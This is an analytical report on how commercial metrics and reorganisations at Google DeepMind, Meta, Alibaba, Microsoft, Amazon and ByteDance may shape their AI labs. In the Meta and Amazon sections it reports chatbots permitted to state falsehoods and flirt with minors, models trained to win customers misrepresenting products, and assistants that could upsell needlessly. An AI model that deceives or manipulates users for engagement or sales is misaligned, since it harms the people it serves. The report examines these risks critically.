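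Events since early 2026 are the hardest to explain as a pursuit of engagement. In April, as Anthropic was previewing its Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster. Coding became what one engineer called a "big focus". According to Albergotti, Google was then about six months behind the leading models in coding, the use that was consuming most of the industry's computing power. Coding would be an odd priority for a lab pursuing engagement, because people writing software with Gemini don't see search advertisements, and a model that finishes the job in one attempt takes less of their time than one that needs five.

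Competition from rivals and demand from business customers explain the turn to coding better than user numbers do. It came after Anthropic's release, and most of the revenue would go to Cloud. But as Nolan points out, coding ability now underlies consumer products too, such as assistants that organise a person's files or draft documents. Google may want better coding models partly so that the Gemini app can do these things, in which case the push would eventually raise user numbers as well.

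DeepMind has also lost independence in a matter that involved no consumer product. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, despite the promise DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and a group of London staff began campaigning for a union. Google said it would negotiate with them in good faith. OpenAI, which has no consumer parent, signed a similar deal. The agreement is strong evidence that DeepMind's founders could no longer hold Google to their terms, but it is unrelated to product metrics such as time spent in an app.

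### What Google counts in the Gemini app

The public evidence about the app's goals mostly concerns reach. On the day Hassabis stepped back, he and Pichai each wrote to a worried staff, and both cited more than 950 million monthly users. Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" in the same sentence. Neither mentioned time spent or return visits. When Google launched its Nano Banana image editor in 2025, the figures that got attention were 13 million first-time users of the app in four days and, later, five billion image requests.

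These numbers don't establish what targets Google sets for the app team, which matter more for how the model behaves. A team with a target for monthly users can meet it by adding an image editor that people want to try, or by putting the app in front of everyone who buys an Android phone. Android is the world's most popular mobile operating system, so Google can add tens of millions of users without changing Gemini's answers. A target for how many minutes people spend in the app each day would be more dangerous, because the easiest way to meet it may be to change how the model talks.

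Google measures engagement per user in the app, but it has not disclosed whether the app team has to raise that number or whether anyone's bonus depends on it.

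## What do Meta's reorganisations show?

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, was using AI to raise engagement years before it offered a chatbot, so its record goes back further than Google's. In one early case, the company reportedly steered a team assigned to deal with AI's harms away from work that might have slowed growth.

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped build the company's algorithms, to start a team that would examine how they affected society. The team, later called Responsible AI, began with five people and hoped to become the office that reviewed AI projects and stopped harmful ones. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, describes an early proposal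 to detect comments with extreme views and hide them unless a user clicked to see them. Former employees told her it was hard to get money for work that didn't help Facebook grow, and many of the team's ideas were never carried out.

The team received the money in September 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump accused social networks of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and made AI bias, meaning models that treat some groups of users worse than others, its top priority. The team grew and built a tool that compares a model's accuracy across groups. The team never got a mandate to change the systems that recommend posts and groups, although a Facebook researcher had found in 2016 that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from recommendations. Hao concluded that work on bias helped Facebook avoid regulation that could hamper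 its growth, while work on misinformation would have reduced growth directly.

Facebook disputed this. A spokesperson said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that teams across the company shared the work on misinformation. Hao got a list of those efforts and found no team with a mandate to limit misinformation by changing the recommendations.

Hao inferred the motive, and politics could explain much of what she found, since even a company without user targets might have wanted to avoid a fight with the US president. A former researcher told her that policy staff under Joel Kaplan, a company vice president and a Republican, had blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. A spokesman for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern of such behaviour and declined to discuss the detector on the record.

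The evidence about ordinary engineering practice is better. Krishna Gade, who managed the news feed's engineers from 2016 to 2018, described on the record how Facebook A/B tested each new model and discarded those that reduced engagement too much, even if they were meant to catch harmful posts. Engineers' pay depended on engagement and growth, while fairness tests were optional, an arrangement that causes problems in the multitask model. Another former researcher said his team had proposed showing less depressing material to users who seemed depressed, but leaders hesitated because it would lower engagement. Facebook said it could find no documentation of the proposal.

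### From FAIR to Superintelligence Labs

Responsible AI dealt with the algorithms in Facebook's products, while a separate group did basic research. In 2013 the company had created two AI groups. FAIR, under Yann LeCun, did fundamental research, and Applied Machine Learning, which Quiñonero soon led, put AI into products. This resembled the division of jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But from the start, FAIR's freedom depended on Zuckerberg's interest. Both groups sat beside his desk, and a former leader recalled that he moved people closer or further away as they gained or lost his favour.

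After ChatGPT appeared, Zuckerberg spent billions on generative AI outside FAIR. By April 2025 several of FAIR's leading people had left, including its head, Joelle Pineau. LeCun told Fortune (2025) that the lab was not "dying a slow death" and was returning to long-term research. Meta also released its Llama 4 models that April. They disappointed developers, and Meta denied accusations that it had manipulated benchmarks. After leaving Meta, LeCun said the results had been "fudged a little bit" (Buntz, 2026, *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race*).

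Meta then reorganised repeatedly. In May 2025 it split its generative AI staff into one team for products and another for the underlying models. In June, according to a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg put both teams, FAIR and a new lab for building the next generation of models into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head was Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI companies. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Huang reported in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* that by August Meta was planning four groups: the new lab, called TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), a product group that included the Meta AI assistant, an infrastructure group, and FAIR.

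The model builders and the assistant's developers therefore shared a boss, as they had at Google since the previous October. The timing suggests that competition prompted the reorganisation more than user numbers did. Meta's apps were still growing, and the reorganisation came after one of its models compared badly with rivals.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, affecting FAIR, the product group and infrastructure but not TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make decisions. LeCun left in November. Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash* (2026) reports that he left rather than answer to Wang. He had also long doubted that large language models, TBD Lab's focus, could reach human-level intelligence, and he may well have left over either issue. FAIR's long-term research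 lost out to a different kind of AI research, and the product group also lost jobs.

### The dispute between Wang and the product executives

TBD Lab soon had its own conflict with the rest of the company. In autumn 2025 Wang disagreed with two of Zuckerberg's longest-serving executives, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The New York Times first reported the dispute in December, relying on unnamed sources, and Keegan and Molla summarise the story in *Reports*. Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to use Instagram and Facebook data to help train Meta's new frontier model, so that the model would improve the social feeds and the advertising business. Wang replied that Meta should first catch up with OpenAI and Google and turn to products later.

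Training on this data could mean teaching a model how people write and what their photographs show, or teaching it to predict what they will watch next. Cox and Bosworth's purpose makes the second more likely, at least as part of the plan, which would have brought engagement data into the frontier model. Cox was familiar with the risks because in 2017 he had formed a task force on whether maximising engagement made Facebook's users more polarised. It found a correlation and proposed fixes, some of which it admitted were "antigrowth", but Facebook did not adopt most of them.

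Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) reports that Wang's researchers saw many Meta executives as interested only in social media, while they themselves wanted to build "godlike" superintelligence. Wang's side of the argument was therefore about speed and ambition. Nobody in the published accounts objected that training on engagement data might make the model manipulative.

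The dispute also involved $2 billion. According to Keegan and Molla's summary, Meta asked Bosworth to cut that sum from the budget of Reality Labs, the division he ran, which makes glasses and virtual-reality headsets, and the money would go to Wang's frontier AI division. Some later retellings are vague about where it was to go. Meta said that the next year's budget was not final, and Slashdot's summary says that the company disputes the claim. In January 2026 Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company’s Reality Labs Division* (2026) reported cuts at Reality Labs but described a shift of money into AI wearables, such as glasses. The cuts were therefore real, but the report doesn't establish that Wang's division received $2 billion.

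If he did, this was winner-picking in Stein's sense, at the expense of a loss-making division. It would also have been awkward for Bosworth, because he was losing budget to a newcomer who had just rejected his advice.

Wang seems to have got his way on putting better models before products. TBD Lab had "a few dozen" researchers and engineers in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025), and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said it would focus on the frontier for the next one to two years. By June 2026 it had about 100 researchers in an area that staff needed special badges to enter. The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* reports that Wang was still putting better models first in discussions with Zuckerberg, while some other leaders were more concerned with getting products out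 quickly. One insider said that Wang talked to staff about AI that might solve the world's problems, at odds with others' focus on social media.

Cox and Bosworth nevertheless got much of what they wanted from the finished model. Muse Spark, the lab's first model, came out in April 2026. Reuters' *Alexander Wang's Meta Superintelligence Lab Releases First AI Model* (2026) described it as compact and meant for WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Meta's glasses. Outsiders could still hardly test it in June, because Meta had deployed it mainly in its own products. The Financial Times reported that Meta expected Muse models to improve how it targets content and advertising, and to run assistants, business agents and digital avatars. Muse Spark contained some code and data from Llama 4, and Wang annoyed the Llama team by suggesting that his lab had built it from scratch. Meta has not disclosed whether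 it trained Muse on records of what people watch and share.

### What the models do for time spent

Li told investors in July 2026 that Meta's revenue depends on how engaging its apps are and how well it makes money from that engagement. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta credited AI with improving both. Time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations, and time spent watching video on Facebook grew 9%. Meta showed 14% more advertisements and charged 12% more for each one. Combined, these increases come to about 28%, close to the 27% growth in advertising revenue, so slightly more than half of that growth came from showing more advertisements. Li attributed the increase in advertisements to more users and engagement and to changes in how many advertisements Meta places in its apps.

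The best single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised the number of sessions by 0.15%. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would open it five or six more times a year. If all of Instagram's two billion daily users were like that person, the change would produce 30 million extra visits a day. A gain too small for any user to notice can therefore be worth a lot of money, which explains why Meta would want its best AI researchers to work on ranking.

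A language model labels every public post on Instagram by topic and tone. A separate ranking system combines those labels with a user's history to predict how the user will respond to each post, and decides what to show first. Meta began using Muse models for part of the labelling in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which it released Muse Spark, although Wang had argued for leaving products until later.

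This is good evidence that the lab's work serves engagement, but weaker evidence that engagement has changed the model. A model can accurately label a video as "cooking, cheerful", and the ranking system can then use the label to keep someone scrolling. Because the metric is in the ranking system, it doesn't reward Muse for flattering users. Meta's product metrics have influenced the lab's agenda, or at least how its results are used, without necessarily entering Muse's training.

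That separation may not last. Meta is developing what Li called "LLM-native recommender systems", in which a language model would make the recommendations instead of only labelling posts. She said the company had further trained a large model on recommendation data and that it improved predictably with scale. This is close to what Cox and Bosworth reportedly wanted in 2025. Li did not say which team had trained the model or whether it was related to Muse. If Meta later built its chatbot on such a model, the chatbot would start with detailed knowledge of what holds people's attention.

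Language models could also give users more control. Instagram lets people change their recommendations by writing instructions in plain words, and Facebook has a similar feature. Someone trying to stop drinking could ask for no more cocktail videos, a wish the company couldn't learn from clicks alone. This could align recommendations better with what users want. Li's evidence that Facebook's version works was that over 80% of its users kept using it. That figure measures retention and doesn't show whether the recommendations changed as users asked, since people might keep using the feature because their earlier requests hadn't worked.

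Meta measures its assistant in a similar way. Zuckerberg said 60% more people used it each day after the company rebuilt it and added Muse Spark. Some of the increase probably came from a better model, but the rebuilding may have made the assistant easier to find. His plans for Muse Image and Muse Video are more obviously about engagement. He wants them to fill the apps with "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content", so the feeds would no longer be limited to what friends and creators have made.

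### How Meta divides its chips and people

Zuckerberg told investors that "a substantial amount" of Meta's compute goes into training models so that the company can be a leading lab. The rest goes to the existing apps and advertising, new consumer products, business agents, developer tools and possibly direct sales of computing capacity. He gave no percentages, and "a substantial amount" could mean 25% or 60%. His statement shows that training is a priority, but not that it takes precedence when the feed teams want the same machines.

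Zuckerberg said other companies had offered to buy Meta's compute at a large premium over what Meta had paid for it. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because Meta could earn more by building intelligence on top of it. This reasoning gives the lab some protection from pressure to sell its compute, but it also commits the lab to producing models that earn more than Meta could get by selling that compute. It would be hard to show that research on how models deceive people meets that standard.

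Zuckerberg, not Wang, has authority over the chips. In January 2026 he created Meta Compute, an infrastructure organisation that reports directly to him. Storyboard18 interprets this as a tightening of his control and cites people who say that Wang found his constant oversight stifling. The complaint is unusual because Wang was supposed to have been given autonomy. Zuckerberg's office is inside TBD Lab's work area, and this closeness keeps Cox and Bosworth from redirecting the lab but lets Zuckerberg redirect it whenever he likes.

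Money had become tighter by the summer. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta spent $31.1 billion on equipment and buildings and had only $784 million of free cash flow, though it still held $90.3 billion in cash and securities. Meta made its cuts outside research, although the theory of internal capital markets predicts cuts to research when money is short. It made about 8,000 people redundant in May, and by the end of September its workforce was 15% smaller than a year earlier, according to Veiga. Li attributed part of the growth in pay to hiring AI talent. Meta's frontier lab has so far gained from the shortage of money, which the lab's own spending helped to cause.

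Meta has also required other staff to help train its models. In March 2026 it created an Applied AI organisation and moved engineers into it to collect training data (Fortune, 2026). By June the organisation had 6,500 people, about one in twelve Meta employees and 65 times as many as TBD Lab. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, describes skilled engineers whom Meta drafted to label data, some of whom called the unit "the gulag". Even the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta also planned to record how employees used their computers and train models on the recordings, but withdrew parts of the plan after protests.

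Meta moved thousands of engineers to work that supplies data to the models. If product managers had taken over the lab, they would have moved researchers into the feed teams instead. The type of data matters too, because recordings of someone filling in a spreadsheet can teach an agent to fill in spreadsheets but contain very little about what makes a teenager watch another video.

Rivals' models have also taken some pressure off the lab, because a product team that can rent a good model doesn't need to rush its own researchers. Meta used Anthropic's Claude to power and test a consumer agent during its development, according to four people cited in The Next Web's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*, which summarises another New York Times report. Both companies declined to comment. But one person said the public version would use Meta's own model, which would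 give executives a reason to care whether that model is ready by the launch date.

### The rules for Meta's chatbots

Internal rules and court documents show more clearly how Meta has weighed engagement against safety in its chatbots. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of a Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic conversations with a child. They also allowed false statements, because no policy required accuracy. For example, a chatbot could tell a person that healing crystals were a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

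Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Lax rules can result from carelessness, so they don't prove that Meta was pursuing engagement, but employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on it. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on these reported remarks. If their account is accurate, the pressure came from the chief executive and concerned how the chatbots talked, which is more serious than a target for user numbers.

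In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. The messages show that members of Meta's child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to companions that could have romantic conversations with minors. According to notes of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the staff had proposed, and wanted Meta to explain its approach in terms of choice and opposition to censorship. An employee wrote in March that Zuckerberg had also turned down parental controls. Stone replied that the state had selected documents to give a misleading picture, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots. Also in January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

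The reasons in the meeting notes are ideological. An executive who dislikes censorship might loosen a chatbot's rules even if nobody counted its users, so the notes support an explanation based on Zuckerberg's preferences at least as well as one based on product metrics. The two employees' account gives more support to the explanation based on metrics. Under both explanations, Zuckerberg had the power to overrule the safety staff, and this evidence indicates that he used it.

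The rules matter more because, until April 2025, Meta chose training examples for its companion characters partly by what kept users talking. A company that does this relies on its content rules to exclude answers that are engaging but harmful. If the rules that Reuters obtained were already in force, they would not have excluded an answer simply for being false, so the character team could have followed its instructions and still taught its models to mislead people.

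Most of these events came before Muse, and Meta has since had financial reasons to be careful. Its $18 billion settlement with the states over teenagers' mental health requires it to take steps to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook and to put teenagers in accounts suited to their age. The settlement concerns social media, so it does not directly limit how a chatbot treats a lonely adult.

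### A protected lab or a renamed one?

Analysts disagreed about Meta's intentions almost from the start. One told Fortune (2025) that the company depended less on research than on using AI to increase its daily users. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told the magazine that Meta was determined to build "the best and most powerful AI models, period". Superintelligence Labs would be a product organisation on the first view and a research lab funded by a social media company on the second.

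TBD Lab fits the second reading fairly well. It had a small staff, the chief executive's support, permission to put products second, and thousands of people elsewhere preparing data. Its researchers could also leave easily. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left for OpenAI after seven months, and Meta had offered some recruits packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The bargaining models predict that headquarters will treat such people generously.

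This reading does not easily explain what happened to FAIR. FAIR had the longest horizon of any part of Meta and the least connection to products, and it lost staff and its founding director while TBD Lab grew. Zuckerberg protected a project to overtake rivals, not research in general. An alignment researcher whose work slowed the next Muse model could have expected little of that protection. Wang has created a new safety team, known inside Meta as "To Be Aligned", but the company has not said how many people or chips the team has, or whether it can delay a launch.

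In June 2026 Meta made Dawn Song, a computer security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, its vice president of AI research. Colleagues from Virtue AI, a company she founded that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, joined Meta with her. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* reports that she answers to Nat Friedman and calls him the head of Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web calls him Meta's head of AI product. If the second description is right, Song reports to the executive responsible for products, who will find it easier to show results than she will.

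Song's stated priority is agents that do economically valuable work (Chow, 2026, *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). Her team at Berkeley had just released a test of how well agents do such work. This aim is commercial, but like Google's turn to coding, it is a poor match for a company trying to maximise the minutes people spend on its products.

Meta's main new consumer product, also called Muse, is an agent of this kind. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for it by October 2026. Before the launch, Meta had considered charging up to $199.99 a month. A monthly fee gives a company less reason to want long sessions, because every task uses compute and a subscriber who chats for hours is more expensive to serve. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg plans to make the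 agent ten times more efficient with compute within a year. Subscription revenue still depends on retention, though, so Meta would profit from an agent that people feel unable to do without, whether or not it saves them time.

On balance, Meta's product metrics have influenced what the company does with its models more than the order in which TBD Lab builds them. The only evidence that metrics were used in training comes from models older than Muse. The lack of such evidence for Muse means little, because Muse Spark is proprietary.

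The next place to look may be Meta's business agents, which more than a million businesses use each week to answer customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg expects that businesses will increasingly pay only when Meta achieves results for them, as they do with advertising. Payment for each sale creates an incentive to exaggerate, and El and Zou found that models trained to win over simulated customers misrepresented products more often. Li's example was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company that reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than a year earlier, but she gave no figure for how many customers paid for something they didn't need.

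## Do Alibaba, Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance and xAI show the same pattern?

These five companies have more mixed businesses than Google or Meta. Alibaba, Microsoft and Amazon run some of the world's largest clouds, ByteDance has a fast-growing one, and SpaceX rents chips to xAI's rivals. A lab inside such a company competes for chips with both paying customers and the company's own apps. At Alibaba, researchers confronted their managers about this competition in March 2026, the day after their technical lead resigned.

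### The break-up of the Qwen team

Alibaba gets more than 70% of its revenue from e-commerce, but AI developers know it best for Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download and adapt. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) puts Qwen's downloads at more than a billion. Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen team since 2022, resigned on 3 March 2026, a day after the team released four small models for devices such as phones. The head of post-training left at about the same time, and the head of Qwen's coding models had gone to Meta in January.

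Lin's team had trained its models from start to finish, with its own staff for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure. Tongyi Lab, its parent organisation, planned to split the team by function and merge the parts with other groups. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, which translates reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost, says that this would have reduced what Lin managed. He had argued for a year for integrating the stages of training more closely. According to Caixin's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026), he also wanted more independence over infrastructure while Alibaba Cloud was prioritising products.

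A split by function doesn't show that Alibaba imposed a product metric. ByteDance also organises its main models by stage of training, and a company might do this to keep teams from duplicating work. Qwen had begun making image and speech models that overlapped with other teams' work. The split could still matter later, because the head of one stage probably can't refuse a product manager's request as easily as someone who controls a whole model.

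### Why customers could get chips more easily

When senior executives met the team on 4 March, staff asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen's own researchers were short of chips and permission to hire. Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Zhou Jingren, head of Tongyi Lab and chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, replied that the difference had several historical causes and that the company was working on a broader plan.

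The way Alibaba reports revenue may be another cause. It tells investors how much its cloud division earns from outside customers, and that figure rises when a start-up rents a chip but not when Qwen's researchers use the same chip. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, wants the figure to reach $100 billion a year by 2030. That target would give managers a reason to serve customers first, though Zhou did not say that it had left the researchers with fewer chips.

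Poor coordination may have made the shortage worse. Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) reports that utilisation was only 50% over the Lunar New Year because separate units held their own computing resources. If so, some of the chips the researchers needed may have sat idle elsewhere in the company.

### The Qwen app and the rumoured user target

Alibaba was also trying to win consumers. It launched the Qwen app in November 2025, and Caixin (2026) put its monthly users at more than 100 million within two months. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) reports that Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan, more than $400 million, promoting the app over Chinese New Year. Yicai's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* cites the research firm QuestMobile, which found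 that Qwen's daily users peaked at 73.5 million, compared with 145 million for ByteDance's Doubao. Caixin puts Qwen's figure at only 40 million. The chips used to serve these users were not available for research.

After Lin left, people on X claimed that Alibaba had imposed daily-user targets on the model team. This is only a rumour, but if true, it would make Qwen one of the clearest cases of inheritance. Feng, a software entrepreneur, lists it among four popular explanations in the blog post *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* and warns that such details are hard to verify. Other commentators have guessed at different targets. Recode China AI suggested that commercial success had replaced download counts, while 正见TrueView (2026), in *周靖人走下主舞台*, argued that Alibaba now judges its AI work by how many tokens it sells. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and cloud companies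 usually charge for them by the million. None of these writers cites an employee or a document as evidence for the target.

The evidence of general commercial pressure is better. LatePost reported that Alibaba regarded Qwen's standing among open-source developers as a means to cloud revenue and a "super AI app". Some executives thought giving models away hurt sales of access to them, and some called Qwen 3.5 a "half-finished product". But the complaint isn't evidence of which product the executives had in mind, because an unfinished model is a problem for any business.

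Lu gives a rival account, based on one unnamed insider. Alibaba sometimes sets several teams to work on the same important project, which is known as a horse race. The insider said that Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, who worked on models that combine several kinds of input, and that Zhou Hao, newly hired from Google DeepMind, was likely to be next. Hoi's results had reportedly been disappointing, so Lin seems to have been winning, but Lin may still have resented having to compete again, this time with a newcomer. On this account, Lin left because of how Alibaba manages people, and the app's user numbers had little to do with it.

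The accounts are compatible, since a company that wants faster commercial results may well both reorganise a team and give it internal rivals. The best-supported claim is that cloud demand affected the team's resources, because staff raised it in front of the executives and Zhou acknowledged the difference in access.

### What Alibaba did next

At the March meeting, executives said repeatedly that Qwen's base model was the whole group's top priority and that the restructuring was an expansion. Wu apologised for poor communication about the shortage of computing power, according to Recode China AI. The next day he announced a task force to direct resources from across the company to model development (Reuters, *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*, 2026). He also promised to keep releasing open models.

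Later in March, Wu put Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app and three other units into a new group called Alibaba Token Hub, which he runs. The lab would create tokens, a cloud service would distribute them to businesses, and the app teams would find uses for them (Chen, 2026, *China's Alibaba Sets Up New Token Group to Revamp AI Business*).

Tokens are an odd measure for a company with both a cloud business and a consumer app. If a business customer pays by the token, a longer answer brings in more money. In the free app, a longer answer costs Alibaba more and benefits the company only if longer conversations bring people back. A lab that trained one model for both would therefore have no consistent commercial reason to make its answers long.

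In June, Wu merged Tongyi Lab with Future Life Lab, which makes video models, into a division called Token Foundry. Future Life Lab had belonged to Alibaba's shopping sites, under a scientist who was also technology chief of the company's advertising arm (Chen, 2026, *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*). The merger moved a model lab out of the shopping business, the opposite of what one would expect if the shopping executives were taking control of research.

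Alibaba now reports the labs' results with those of its consumer and office AI products. In the September quarter of 2026, this segment had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan, three times the loss of a year earlier. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba blamed greater investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen app. The loss fits the promise to make models a priority, but it could also come largely from the cost of answering users for free. Alphabet, by contrast, keeps the cost of its general models out of its product segments.

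Cloud revenue in the same quarter was 61 billion yuan, up 53% from a year earlier, and the cloud division made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan. Revenue from outside customers grew 64%. Cloud therefore has more financial influence on Qwen than the app does, although the app has considerable influence over how computing power is allocated.

Wu has linked research to one consumer metric, user retention. In November 2026 he told analysts that an app without a distinctive and stronger model might fail to keep its users (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*). This argument helps the model team get funding because it makes retention a reason to pay for better models. It would be less effective at winning funding for alignment research that users never notice.

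The team's leadership has changed. Zhou Jingren became Alibaba's chief scientist in June and moved to a new institute for frontier research. 正见TrueView interprets this as a loss of operating power, while Alibaba called it recognition of his work and a plan for the future. In September, Dayiheng Liu became head of Qwen's language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. In March, Liu had raised the staff's questions about resources with management. 杨 (2026), in *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*, reports that after Lin's departure, Liu ran initial training and temporarily oversaw post-training and coding. His promotion suggests that Alibaba did not punish him for raising those questions, but nobody has reported whether he controls every stage of training, as Lin did.

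Lin has since founded a start-up, Pragmatik Labs. In November, Qwen denied an online report that Zhou Hao, its head of post-training, had left, and said it would sue the publisher. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reports that the original report got a character in Zhou's name wrong, which is another reason to be careful with rumours about the team's targets.

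The chip shortage may be easing. 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026) reports that Qwen is training its next model on chips designed by T-Head, Alibaba's chip business. But Wu has said that changes in computing policy around the world may force Alibaba to scale back its long-term data centre plans. If that happens, its researchers and customers will again compete for the same machines.

### Microsoft separates its lab from Copilot

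Microsoft began more like Google. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who ran the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, announced a superintelligence team to build the company's own frontier models. He led both until March 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, split the roles. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over Copilot for consumers and businesses, and Suleyman concentrated on models.

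Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports such a division, but the division doesn't make research independent of products, because Nadella also expected the new models to improve Microsoft's products and make them cheaper to run. Low cost is a product metric, though it gives a lab no reason to lengthen conversations.

Suleyman said in October 2025 that Microsoft was not chasing engagement or screen time, and he ruled out erotic chatbots. That month the company released a more expressive Copilot character, but also a conversation style meant to challenge the user's assumptions. These statements and design choices are weak evidence about what Microsoft rewards in training. But the statements do show that the head of its lab was willing to publicly reject engagement as a goal while he still ran the consumer app.

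Microsoft has been unusually open about how it divides its AI chips. In January 2026 Amy Hood, its finance chief, told investors that the chips go first to the company's own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, with the remainder going to customers of Azure, its cloud. Hood said that if all the AI chips installed in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, the cloud's growth would have been above 40% instead of 39%.

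By Hood's description, Microsoft therefore puts research ahead of cloud customers, whereas Qwen's staff complained that Alibaba did the reverse. Microsoft's shares fell by about 10% the next day, although investors were also worried about its spending and its dependence on OpenAI. A company that keeps chips for itself risks this kind of reaction, and a less profitable one might have given in to investors.

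The products Microsoft prioritizes mostly serve businesses. At the time of the call, it had sold employers 15 million seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employer may care how often its staff use a tool, but it gains nothing if they spend hours chatting to it. Business revenue, including cloud revenue, influences Microsoft much more than consumer use does.

### Amazon's lab moves towards the cloud

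Amazon's general AI group grew out of a consumer product. Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa, began leading the group in 2023. In December 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, moved it into a new organisation with the teams for chip design and quantum computing. Peter DeSantis, who had spent years building the cloud business, took charge of the new organisation, and Prasad left the company.

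The group builds the Nova models, which businesses rent through Amazon's cloud, and Nova Act, a service for making agents that operate a web browser. Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, uses both Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon sells access to Claude and owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it can profit from the cloud and improve Alexa even when Nova falls behind. This gives the lab some freedom but also makes it less necessary to Amazon.

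Purchases are the consumer metric most likely to affect Amazon's models. In October 2025 the company told investors that customers who used Rufus, its shopping assistant, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that it expected Rufus to add more than $10 billion in annual sales. The 60% figure overstates Rufus's effect if people use it mainly when they already intend to buy something.

Suppose a shopper tells an AI assistant that her vacuum cleaner has lost suction. An $8 filter may be the best answer, but a new $300 machine would add far more to sales. Training the assistant on completed purchases could teach it to recommend the machine. Amazon has not disclosed training Nova this way, and Rufus also uses other models. The sales figures are therefore evidence of how Amazon judges a product, not of how its general AI group trains models. Since the reorganisation, cloud revenue seems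 to be the stronger influence on that group.

### ByteDance's two kinds of research

ByteDance has kept its research group and its chatbot in different departments. Seed develops the models, and a product department called Flow runs the Doubao app. Wu Yonghui, a former Google researcher, joined Seed as head of basic research in early 2025. Seed has close to 2,000 employees according to Cheng and 1,500 according to Caixin, compared with slightly more than 100 in the core Qwen team.

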